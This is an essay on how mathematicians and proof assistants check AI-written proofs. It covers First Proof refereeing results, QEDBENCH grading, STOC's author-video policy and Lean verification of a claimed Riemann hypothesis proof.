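The organisers had also tested public models on the questions. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. One of those two was nearly identical to an existing proof. For another question, a sketch of the proof was available online, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps.

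Some solutions looked right at first and later turned out to be wrong. OpenAI posted ten attempts by an unreleased model on 14 February, and its chief scientist said six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave the number as "at least five". The company had thought its proof for the second question was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers and other mathematicians commented on the problem.

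*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an error from this batch that was particularly hard to find. An AI system called Aletheia answered the seventh question with a proof that contained a fatal mistake. The proof also assumed that certain groups of symmetries can be written as groups of matrices. This isn't true in general, but specialists accept it as a convention in questions like this one. The paper points out that an AI checker could easily object to the harmless convention and miss the fatal mistake.

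Mathematicians still judge many AI proofs informally after publication. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the company had withdrawn three of the proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. Those 17 are less than 5 per cent of the total, but people had only had four days to find errors.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

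The second batch was much more like journal refereeing. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems from other mathematicians, in fields ranging from probability to topology. Each had an unpublished human solution of at most eight pages, which an expert had checked. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves to make sure nobody helped them. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, and could write up to 12 pages per problem.

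One of the four systems was simply ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Two others, ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness, were harnesses built mainly around the same model. A harness is a program that calls a model many times, for example to split up a problem or check earlier work. The fourth, Princeton's Momus, was a harness for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its makers reported that technical faults had spoiled some runs.

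About 30 specialists refereed the solutions. They didn't know which system had written each one, but they did know that they were reading AI-written proofs, and the organisers didn't mix in any human ones. So the results can't show whether the AI label made the referees stricter. There were four possible grades:

- essentially flawless, if the referee had only stylistic objections
- minor revisions, if there were a few errors that were easy to correct
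- major revisions, if a flaw would take significant work to fix
- reject, if it wasn't clear that anyone could save the strategy.

The first two grades counted as passes. The editors read the referees' reports and settled on one grade for each solution.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
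| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine grades because server errors stopped it from answering Problem 6. Altogether, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Of the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil passed six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four. But *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system's model calls cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the model alone.

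A solution could pass even if it was badly written. The editors told referees that a comprehensible and correct solution should be graded "minor revisions" or better, even if its exposition or citations were poor. Three systems passed Problem 2 with solutions that closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, but did not properly credit it. The editors remarked that a journal would probably have rejected one of these solutions immediately if a human had submitted it.

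### Detail in the wrong places

The referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems explained the routine parts of an argument in great detail but rushed through the hardest steps. In Problem 9, for example, the UCLA system explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. At the hardest steps, the systems sometimes called a crucial claim standard without justifying it, and sometimes cited a paper that didn't contain it.

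Problem 3 is a good example because its easy part needs only school mathematics. You have some non-negative weights that add up to 1, and you keep each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, the weights you keep add up to p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights are, the total you keep is at least p with probability at least p.

Most values above 1/3 are easy to rule out. Suppose that there are two weights of 1/2, and that p is between 1/2 and 1. The total reaches p only if you keep both weights, which has probability p², and p² is less than p. Now suppose that there are three weights of 1/3, and that p is between 1/3 and 1/2. You need to keep at least two of them, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is again less than p, because

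p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is positive when p is less than 1/2.

The hard part is showing that the inequality holds when p is at most 1/3. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for the whole range might be as hard as proving a conjecture that had been open for almost 40 years.

The UCLA system correctly handled the values that are easy to rule out. For p up to 1/3, it and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both relied on two lemmas, one comparing arbitrary weights with equal weights and the other estimating the chance when the weights are equal. Both systems attributed their lemmas to published work, but the referees couldn't find the lemmas in the cited sources.

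The referees constructed a counterexample to the comparison lemma in the UCLA system's solution, so the lemma was false. They noted that a slightly weaker version of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's comparison lemma would be a form of an open conjecture, so that solution had, at best, an enormous gap. Both looked like ordinary lemmas with references. ProofCouncil passed by proving a weaker result, that the inequality holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and when p is 2/k and k is at least 6. The result for 2/k appeared to be new.

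ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler mistake in Problem 5, which concerns a curve that moves at random. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over curves such that, if the starting curve is drawn from it, the curve at any later time has the same distribution. The problem was to decide whether there can be more than one invariant measure.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro first showed that at least one invariant measure exists, which was fairly easy and already known. To rule out others, it needed a property that held for every starting curve. Roughly, the curve must have no chance of later being in any set that has probability zero under the known invariant measure. The theorem it cited for this covers only almost every starting curve, so it allows exceptions with total probability zero.

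The exceptions to an "almost every" theorem matter because a second invariant measure can be concentrated on exactly those exceptions. A much simpler process shows how. Suppose it can be in state a or b and never moves, and that the property holds if it starts at a but fails if it starts at b. The distribution that always gives a is invariant, and the property holds for almost every starting state under it because b has probability zero. But the distribution that always gives b is also invariant, and under it the process always starts where the property fails.

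All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had labeled the property the key point of the argument. ProofCouncil's solution also depended on a property of this kind, but it proved the property using a carefully derived estimate. All three referees rated that solution essentially flawless.

The clearest case of a misleading citation was in Problem 4. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 in a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

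In at least seven of the 22 solutions that didn't pass, a decisive step depended on a citation that didn't support it. Other failures were easier to recognise. At least five solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, and two others were attempts to prove something false.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8 was generally clear and explained easy material at length, but it covered the most important step in one vague paragraph that cited well-known works irrelevant to the claim. A reader who checked random lines of such a proof would mostly see careful work. Journal referees often slow down when an author suddenly gives less detail, and this habit would have been useful in checking this solution.

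### Gaps that the referees filled

The referees also filled gaps in solutions that passed. In Problem 7, the UCLA system used the word "admissible" throughout its proof without defining it. The referees assumed it referred to a condition in the problem, and found the proof correct on that reading. In the same problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro calculated something by one of several possible methods, but the only clue to which one was a single word near the end. In Problem 2, a referee found one of the UCLA system's steps unclear, but it turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

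Referees give human authors the same kind of help. In these cases, the referees had enough expertise to work out what was missing and check that it was right, though this could take a lot of effort. One referee thought the UCLA system's proof for Problem 6 was essentially flawless but found it hard to check line by line, because the technical arguments were tangled together and the system hadn't explained their purpose.

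Focusing on a proof's overall strategy would not always have helped. In the middle of its solution to Problem 1, ProofCouncil summarised how it would finish the proof, and a referee considered the summary "at best misleading". The proof was still valid, because the technical details were all correct and didn't depend on the summary, but a reader who relied on the summary could have misunderstood it.

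### When a gap was too large

Some referees asked the editors how to decide between minor and major revisions when a solution had an error or a gap. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician in the field fixing it. If the referee was confident enough in the result that nobody would need to review the fix, the solution needed only minor revisions.

This is stricter than asking whether a proof can be fixed, because the fix may still need checking. Under the editors' rule, a solution whose fix needs checking would require major revisions and would not pass.

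A solution could also be rejected over a missing step that was probably true. In its solution to Problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a claim that it wrongly said was in the literature. One of the papers it cited proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They had some ideas but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

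ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 10 had a similar weakness. It cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. One referee said that the approach works, but that this is far from obvious and needs many more arguments. The solution received a grade of "major revisions". The two lowest grades were therefore not sharply separated, but neither solution came close to passing.

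### How often the referees disagreed

In their summaries, the editors mention different recommendations for only two of the 39 solutions, ProofCouncil's solutions to Problems 1 and 8. For Problem 1, one referee recommended minor revisions because of the writing, and another thought the solution essentially flawless. Neither disagreement affected whether the solution passed. For more than half of the 39, the editors state that all the referees who gave a recommendation gave the same one.

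The First Proof referees agreed with each other much more than the mathematicians at Loughborough did about the logarithm argument, but their task was different. The mathematicians at Loughborough had to call an argument valid or invalid, while a First Proof referee who noticed a small gap could recommend minor revisions. Two referees could therefore give a proof the same grade even if they disagreed about whether the gap made it invalid. Many of the rejected solutions also had problems so serious that even a lenient referee would have rejected them.

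The referees weren't completely independent either. They worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to make their own judgements.

### The third batch

First Proof tested newer models in October 2026. Thirty experts scored the solutions separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness results, on a scale from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and a system that submitted nothing scored 0. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models each system used.

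| System | Main models | Correct solutions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The best systems seem to have improved quickly since June, when ProofCouncil passed six problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five. The June problems were different, though, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

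The negative scores discouraged systems from submitting proofs that were likely to be wrong. If a correct proof scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's score on average only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and had a slightly higher success rate, but it submitted three incorrect proofs, compared with Siege's two. Every solution by Humanize contained major errors.

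Citations had improved but were still a problem. According to First Proof (2026), the referees considered the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. First Proof's announcement doesn't describe how the incorrect solutions failed, so the finding that AI systems hurry past the hardest steps is based mainly on models from the first half of 2026.

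### University-level proofs

Research problems need specialist referees, which limits how many proofs a project can grade. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger number of easier proofs. Five models from 2025 attempted 272 problems at about the level of an advanced undergraduate or first graduate course. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs.

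A complete proof scored 1. A proof that failed to explain a minor point scored 0.9, and one with a small, isolated error scored 0.75. A proof with several small errors, or a larger one that affected other parts of the proof, scored 0.5. A proof with a large mistake near the beginning that invalidated the rest scored 0.25, and a completely wrong proof scored 0.

The pass mark was 0.9, so a proof could pass with a small gap but not with a small false step. In First Proof's second batch, however, a solution with an easily corrected error could pass with minor revisions.

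The experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 86.4 per cent, followed by GPT-5 Pro at 76.8 per cent. Pass rates also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 100 per cent in differential equations, where proofs often follow a standard method, but only 27.3 per cent in combinatorics, where the solver often has to construct something new.

In analysis, the models often got high scores without passing. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to plausible proofs with subtle mistakes, such as confusing pointwise convergence with uniform convergence. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if its values approach a limit at each point separately, and uniformly if a single rate works for every point. If a proof confuses the two, its conclusion may not follow.

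### What an expert may leave out

The researchers prepared two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric allows a solver to omit steps that are trivial to a specialist. The course rubric requires the definitions, methods and detailed reasoning taught in a particular course.

One of the problems shows how much this can matter. It concerns a network of n points, where n is even. For some positive number α, any n/2 points have at least n/2 + αn neighbours between them. The sets W₁, …, Wₖ each contain at least (1 − α)n of the points. The problem is to prove that you can walk from a point in W₁ to a neighbour in W₂, then to a neighbour in W₃, and so on, possibly visiting some points more than once.

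To do this, we can track all the points the walk could have reached at each step. Let U₁ be W₁, and let Uᵢ₊₁ contain every point in Wᵢ₊₁ that has a neighbour in Uᵢ. If Uᵢ has at least n/2 points, then its points have at least n/2 + αn neighbours. At most αn of these are outside Wᵢ₊₁, so Uᵢ₊₁ also has at least n/2 points. Therefore none of the sets is empty, and we can choose a point in Uₖ and trace a walk back to W₁.

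The argument works only if W₁ has at least n/2 points, which requires α to be at most 1/2. The assumptions imply this bound on α, because no set can have more than n neighbours, so n/2 + αn is at most n. A proof that doesn't mention the bound can still score 0.9 and pass under the expert rubric, but a proof that assumes it without justifying it scores 0.75 and fails under the course rubric.

The human experts graded only with the expert rubric, but they still penalised some shortcuts. They often deducted between 0.5 and 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the main part of a derivation, or assumed that a graph was finite to make an argument easier. But in complex analysis, they seem to have accepted unstated steps in standard calculations that some AI graders penalised.

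So these experts usually wanted the most detail where the argument was hardest, which is almost the opposite of how the AI systems in First Proof's second batch distributed detail.

### How collections handle disagreement

Gonzalez and colleagues assigned each proof to two experts whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. This makes the final scores more reliable, but the main text doesn't report how often the first two experts disagreed.

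In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40 per cent of the solutions and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. They disagreed over some intermediate scores even with a detailed marking scheme, partly because ordinary language is ambiguous and partly because grading requires judgement.

A project can also treat disagreement as a separate result. For *RMA* (2026), at least three experts independently judged AI solutions to each problem in First Proof's first batch. A solution counted as correct if all of them accepted it, incorrect if all of them rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise. This rule is demanding, because if three experts judge independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a correct proof, all three will accept it only about 73 per cent of the time.

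*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tried to prevent disagreements about standards. Its graders had to call each proof correct or incorrect, and the organisers told them in advance which omissions and how many mistakes to allow. The graders marked fewer than 3 per cent of the proofs as uncertain. However, they could decline to grade a proof they found too complex or convoluted, so some of the hardest cases may not have received a verdict. Two graders could also disagree about a proof even if both felt certain.

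## Whether expert gap-filling is safe for AI-written proofs

When a mathematician fills a gap in a colleague's proof, the colleague can usually give the missing reason if somebody asks. An AI system may never have had a reason, so giving its proofs the same help could be risky. The worry amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts who read a proof supply missing steps themselves, sometimes on weak grounds.
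2. They do this because they trust that the author had a good reason for each step.
3. In AI-written proofs, the missing steps are often the hardest ones.
4. The prose is polished, so it gives no warning.
5. Therefore experts will accept faulty AI-written proofs.

Relying on experts to fill gaps in AI-written proofs is a serious problem if they will miss false steps so often that their approval stops being good evidence that a proof is correct. Some faulty proofs will get through, but that alone is not very interesting, because referees already pass some faulty proofs written by people.

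### Testing the premises

The first premise has good support. When Weber's eight mathematicians explained why they accepted an assertion they had doubted, they relied on examples alone slightly more often than they built a sub-proof. But nearly all the assertions in the harder arguments were true, so the transcripts show a habit that could let a false step through, but no case in which it did.

The second premise is less secure, and it partly undermines the conclusion. If experts fill gaps because they trust the author, they should fill fewer for an author they don't trust. Buzzard felt less motivated to properly read a paper written by a language model, so he might reject too many AI-written proofs rather than too few.

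Mathematicians also fill gaps because they know the missing reason, not just because they trust the author. All eight of Weber's mathematicians knew that a student had written the five-line proof, but they also knew Euclid's lemma and supplied it. If a reader finds a correct reason for a step, the step is safe whoever wrote it. The dangerous steps are those that a reader accepts without finding a reason, and trust in the author does affect those.

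So the argument works only if experts keep trusting AI systems in that way, which they might. Readers may relax once a system has been right many times in a row, or they may not know that an AI system wrote the proof. They may also read the written proof less carefully because they have heard that a proof assistant checked the theorem.

The main evidence for the third premise is that First Proof's referees saw AI systems hurry past the hardest steps in June 2026. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz made a similar complaint in October, after OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In text messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said that the paper mentioned a lot of earlier work without discussing why it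 could be used despite known impossibility results. A specialist would particularly want that explained. But the result also has a Lean proof, so the missing explanation didn't mean that the theorem was unproved.

Moshkovitz's messages count against the fourth premise too. She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. The bad writing was a reason for doubt, but the theorem was true. Many of the failed solutions in First Proof, however, read smoothly. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, also warn of plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. The quality of an AI system's writing therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether its proof is right.

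Even polished prose can contain a clue, a sudden loss of detail, but a reader from a neighbouring field may not notice it.

### What the experts' successes leave open

One reply to this worry is that experts have done well so far and evidently don't accept every fluent argument. In the two small laboratory studies, mathematicians rejected the clearly mistaken arguments all 60 times, and First Proof's referees noticed proofs glossing over hard steps.

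Neither result measures how often experts miss a false step in a long AI-written proof. The 60 rejections concern only three short arguments. Even if they had concerned 60 false steps chosen at random, they would not rule out a miss rate of about 5 per cent, because readers with that rate would catch all 60 about one time in 20. First Proof's reports contain only the errors that referees found, so some of the 17 solutions that passed could contain a false step that every referee missed.

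To measure how often readers miss errors, researchers need to know where the errors are beforehand, and one way is to plant them. Ahmad and colleagues planted errors in proofs about algorithms, and their computing students chose the right diagnosis only about a third of the time. However, students' results are a poor guide to how experts would do.

In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 experienced reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper. These were errors in clinical research methods, which are quite different from false steps in a deduction, so the figure doesn't carry over to mathematics. Still, referees may miss many errors even when the ones they report are real.

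A similar experiment with AI-written proofs has recently become easier to design. Researchers could start with proofs that have a matching formal version in Lean, so they would know the originals were correct. In some copies they would make one step false, either in a fully detailed passage or in one that merely calls a claim standard. Experts would referee all the copies without knowing which were altered. Comparing the two kinds of passage would test whether calling a claim standard hides errors, and randomly labeling the copies as human-written or AI-written would test the effect of trust.

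Researchers could also formalise solutions that referees have already passed, and count how many contain a step that nobody can formalise without changing the argument. This would take a lot of work, but it would measure mistakes that AI systems actually make rather than planted errors.

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 provides only limited evidence about these mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. This one error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. It is reassuring that somebody found the error so quickly, but that doesn't show how many others remain.

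### Ten unexplained steps

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the author's reliability could matter. Suppose a proof has ten unexplained steps. Each is true with probability 0.98 if a colleague wrote the proof, and with probability 0.80 if an AI system did. The reader tests each step on one example and accepts it if the example works. A true step always passes this check, and a false one passes half the time.

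A colleague's step is true and passes with probability 0.98, and is false and passes with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. So the probability that a step is true, given that it passed, is

0.98/(0.98 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99 for the colleague,
0.80/(0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89 for the AI system.

The proof needs all ten steps, so the modest difference between the values compounds. Raising the unrounded values to the tenth power gives about 0.90 for the colleague and 0.31 for the AI system.

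The reader in this example rejects most of the AI system's proofs, but most of the accepted ones contain a false step. Out of 1,000 proofs from each source, the reader accepts about 904 by the colleague, of which 87 contain a false step, and 349 by the AI system, of which 241 do. To be as confident in the AI system's accepted proofs as in the colleague's, the reader would need a check that misses only about one false step in 25, instead of one in two.

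All this assumes that knowing whether one step is true gives the reader no information about the others, and that each false step independently has a 50% chance of passing. Real mistakes may well be related, and how they are related greatly affects the result.

Suppose 80 per cent of the AI system's proofs have ten true steps and the rest have ten false ones. Each step is still true with probability 0.80, but a bad proof now passes all ten checks only about once in a thousand times, so the reader can be almost certain that any proof that passes is correct. If every proof instead has exactly two false steps, each step is again true with probability 0.80, but every proof the reader accepts is faulty.

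Readers' mistakes may be related too. A second reader who tried a different example for each step, with an independent 50% chance of exposing a false step, would raise the figure from 0.31 to about 0.55, but one who tried the same examples wouldn't raise it at all. False claims at hard steps may also have rarer counterexamples, in which case they would pass a one-example check more than half the time.

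### Making the author supply the reason

A reader can ask for explanations instead of trying to check unexplained steps better. If the AI system explained eight of the ten steps fully enough for the reader to determine whether they were correct, the reader would have to rely on examples for only two, and the probability that an accepted proof is correct would be about 0.79.

It matters which steps the author writes out, because AI systems have often chosen the easy ones. Knowing where a problem is difficult could help a referee check for this. Before testing the AI systems, the organisers of First Proof asked the mathematicians who set the problems to describe what was new or difficult about them, and Abouzaid and colleagues published these statements with the results. For Problem 5, about a randomly moving curve, Jonathan Mattingly explained that one term in the equation is too irregular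 for several classical methods. A referee who knows this can go straight to the place where a solution deals with that term.

For Problem 2, about Möbius bands, Richard Schwartz wrote that people had not known how to use a topological hypothesis in a geometrical problem. So a referee could ask where the solution uses that hypothesis. If it never does, the argument would also prove the result without the hypothesis, and that stronger result may be known to be false. A referee could ask the same question about the five-line proof, which never uses the fact that 3 is prime. Most papers don't come with a statement like Schwartz's from an independent expert, but referees could write down what they expect to be difficult before they read the proof.

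The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a more systematic approach in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). The author breaks the proof into numbered steps. Under each one, the author gives either a short reason that names the facts it uses or a further list of smaller steps. Readers can then examine as much detail as they want. Line 5 of the prime argument might look like this:

5\. Any number b greater than 1 that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that does so too.

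- 5.1. Since b is odd, each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3.
- 5.2. The prime factors of b do not all leave remainder 3.
- 5.3. So at least one of them leaves remainder 1.

Steps 5.1 and 5.3 are fine. The author now has to write a reason under 5.2, but there is none, because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 1. Nothing in the original line showed a reader where to look for the problem.

Lamport recalls expanding a half-page proof from a well-known topology textbook while preparing a class, and realising after five pages that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later, he reread the same proof and could find nothing wrong with it. When he rewrote it as a structured proof, he found the error again within minutes.

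This is only one anecdote, from the person who invented the method. An AI system could also put a false reason or a misleading citation under step 5.2. A structured proof makes it easier to see which claims need checking, but somebody still has to check them.

### Asking authors to explain their work

A reader might hope that a human author has already understood and checked an AI-written proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to ensure that authors do this for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is needed because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area.

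Submissions are public and must name all their authors, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use, and an author must explain each paper in a video.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video covering the problem, main results, proof ideas and main technical difficulties. A listed author must give the talk and be visible in the recording, and an AI system may not present it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

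Under the rules, the video may not correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers therefore still have to find the whole argument in the text, even if the talk is persuasive.

A video can give reviewers some evidence that a person understands the proof, and so might be able to supply a missing reason. It is weaker evidence that the proof is correct, because people can give clear talks about mistaken proofs, as Wiles did. The author also chooses what to explain, and the reviewer can't ask a question like the one from Katz that exposed the flaw in Wiles's proof. A short conversation about steps the reviewer chooses might therefore reveal more than a video, although it would take more of everyone's time.

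Reviewers have little time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, despite a limit of five per author. The programme committee has 99 members. If each paper needed three readers and the committee did all the reading, each member would read about 50 papers. Members can ask outside reviewers for help, but those reviewers belong to the same busy community.

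Reviewers may also use AI, with the authors' consent, as long as it supports their judgement and doesn't replace it. That condition is sensible because AI graders can be generous. Gonzalez and colleagues compared AI and human expert scores for university-level proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 higher on average than the experts', and it sometimes gave credit for persuasive language that wasn't logically sound. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 per cent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 per cent, so Llama must have passed at least two thirds of the proofs that the experts failed.

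Newer models may be much better graders, but the finding is a reason not to treat an AI grader's approval as an independent opinion, especially if a similar model wrote the proof and tends to make the same mistakes.

STOC calls its rules experiments, and authors won't hear whether their papers were accepted until February 2027. Finding out whether the videos helped reviewers find errors would require comparing papers reviewed with and without videos, because acceptance figures won't show this.

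### Proving the result again

Another way to avoid relying on the text is to prove the theorem independently. The new author has to justify each step of the new proof, and can't assume that the original author had reasons that were left out.

One result people could check this way is a faster method for multiplying matrices, from OpenAI's October release. The usual method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The new method takes about n^(9/4), so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. Aaronson notes that it uses a completely different approach from the previous record.

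A separate proof would support the result even if the original paper contained a false step. It would be less useful to someone who wanted to reuse a lemma from that paper, because a different proof might not need the lemma. A second proof also adds less support if it resembles the first, since an author who borrows a mistaken lemma will repeat the mistake. Grunwald's theorem turned out to be false after two proofs of it had been published.

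OpenAI's release also contains proofs of the main consequences of the Unique Games Conjecture that don't rely on the conjecture. An error in one proof wouldn't necessarily affect the others. But the same AI system produced all of them, so they are less independent than work by another group would be.

Re-proving a result takes skilled people a lot of time, and they will do it mainly for results they care about. Probably no one will do it for most of the 372 results that OpenAI released at once.

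### What Lean settles

A proof assistant checks a proof without relying on a generous reader to fill gaps. Lean does this with a fairly small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by an explicit rule. The kernel would not accept line 4 of the five-line proof until somebody cited Euclid's lemma or proved the step another way, and it would never accept line 5 of the prime argument. If the kernel works properly, a complete derivation that passes has no gaps or false steps.

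The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, where k is a whole number, but accidentally allows k to be a fraction when writing the theorem in Lean. Every prime then has this form (7, for example, is 4 × 3/2 + 1), so the formal theorem means only that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept Euclid's proof of it.

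A reader who sees "p = 4k + 1" expects k to be a whole number, and could easily fill in that condition without noticing that it is missing. So gap-filling can mislead people even when they use a proof assistant, although they only have to read a short statement and its definitions carefully, rather than a long proof.

Formalizing the Unique Games Conjecture requires similar care, because a definition that left out the uniqueness condition could turn a famous open problem into a known result. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is good enough. In a unique game, each constraint connects two variables, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. In the 1990s, researchers proved a similar hardness result for games in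 which several values of one variable can go with the same value of the other.

When OpenAI released its results, 42 per cent had complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less concerned about a result on the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The result's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Somebody outside OpenAI had also already repeated the check.

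The remaining 58 per cent still needed human readers or a later formalisation. OpenAI cautioned that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The earlier points about weak grounds, trust and missing hard steps still apply to these papers.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found in collaboration with the company's model Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as 17 million lines of Lean code, so there was no conventional paper to referee.

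The people who maintain and use Lean checked it within about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof met four criteria, which a mathematics blog had published eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement must be correct. The proof uses a statement that was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
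2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove the intended statement. The checkers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
4. The proof must be valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers, including some that outside developers had written in different programming languages.

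The first and third criteria address the risk of proving the wrong theorem. The statement existed before the proof, which helped a great deal because nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Many research problems have no such statement in Mathlib, so someone has to write one and specialists have to check it.

Using several checkers also protects against a bug in one of them that lets an invalid step through. The step would pass every checker only if they all had the same bug, which is unlikely if different people wrote them separately.

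Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked which axioms the proof used. Liu (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明获认证*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depended on just three standard axioms. The check matters because Lean lets users add their own axioms, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line.

In ordinary mathematical prose, the proof might take up more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to read it. No referee could fill the gaps in a text of that length, so a machine had to check the proof. The experts had to make sure that the machine had checked the right statement, which they could do in a day because the statement was short.

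### Proofs that people have yet to understand

A correct theorem can still leave mathematicians with very little understanding. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, thought Alpöge's proof would probably hold up, but said mathematicians would need time to understand something so complicated. Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, made a similar point and added that Alpöge, as a human author, could help explain the ideas.

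In a talk in July, Tao asked what would happen if an AI tool produced a long proof that nobody understood, including the people who had prompted it. Alberto, who writes the blog *The Algorithmic Bridge*, quotes the question and answers that nothing would happen. That seems too pessimistic, because mathematicians can use a theorem in other proofs without understanding why it is true, as they already do with many published results. But they couldn't easily adapt the proof's methods, and new methods are often more useful than the theorem.

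The Leiden Declaration is meant to protect both correctness and understanding. Alper and fifteen other mathematicians and scholars wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Alper and colleagues insist that the human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of a published proof and for its citations. They ask authors to give complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs. They also suggest that mathematical organisations might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools have found.

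These recommendations complement each other. Making authors responsible gives them a reason to check, but doesn't make them able to. A formal proof can catch false steps that responsible authors miss. But the declaration warns that formal versions can mislead, because somebody has to translate between the computer's definitions and the ordinary ones. A description written by a person can help readers judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

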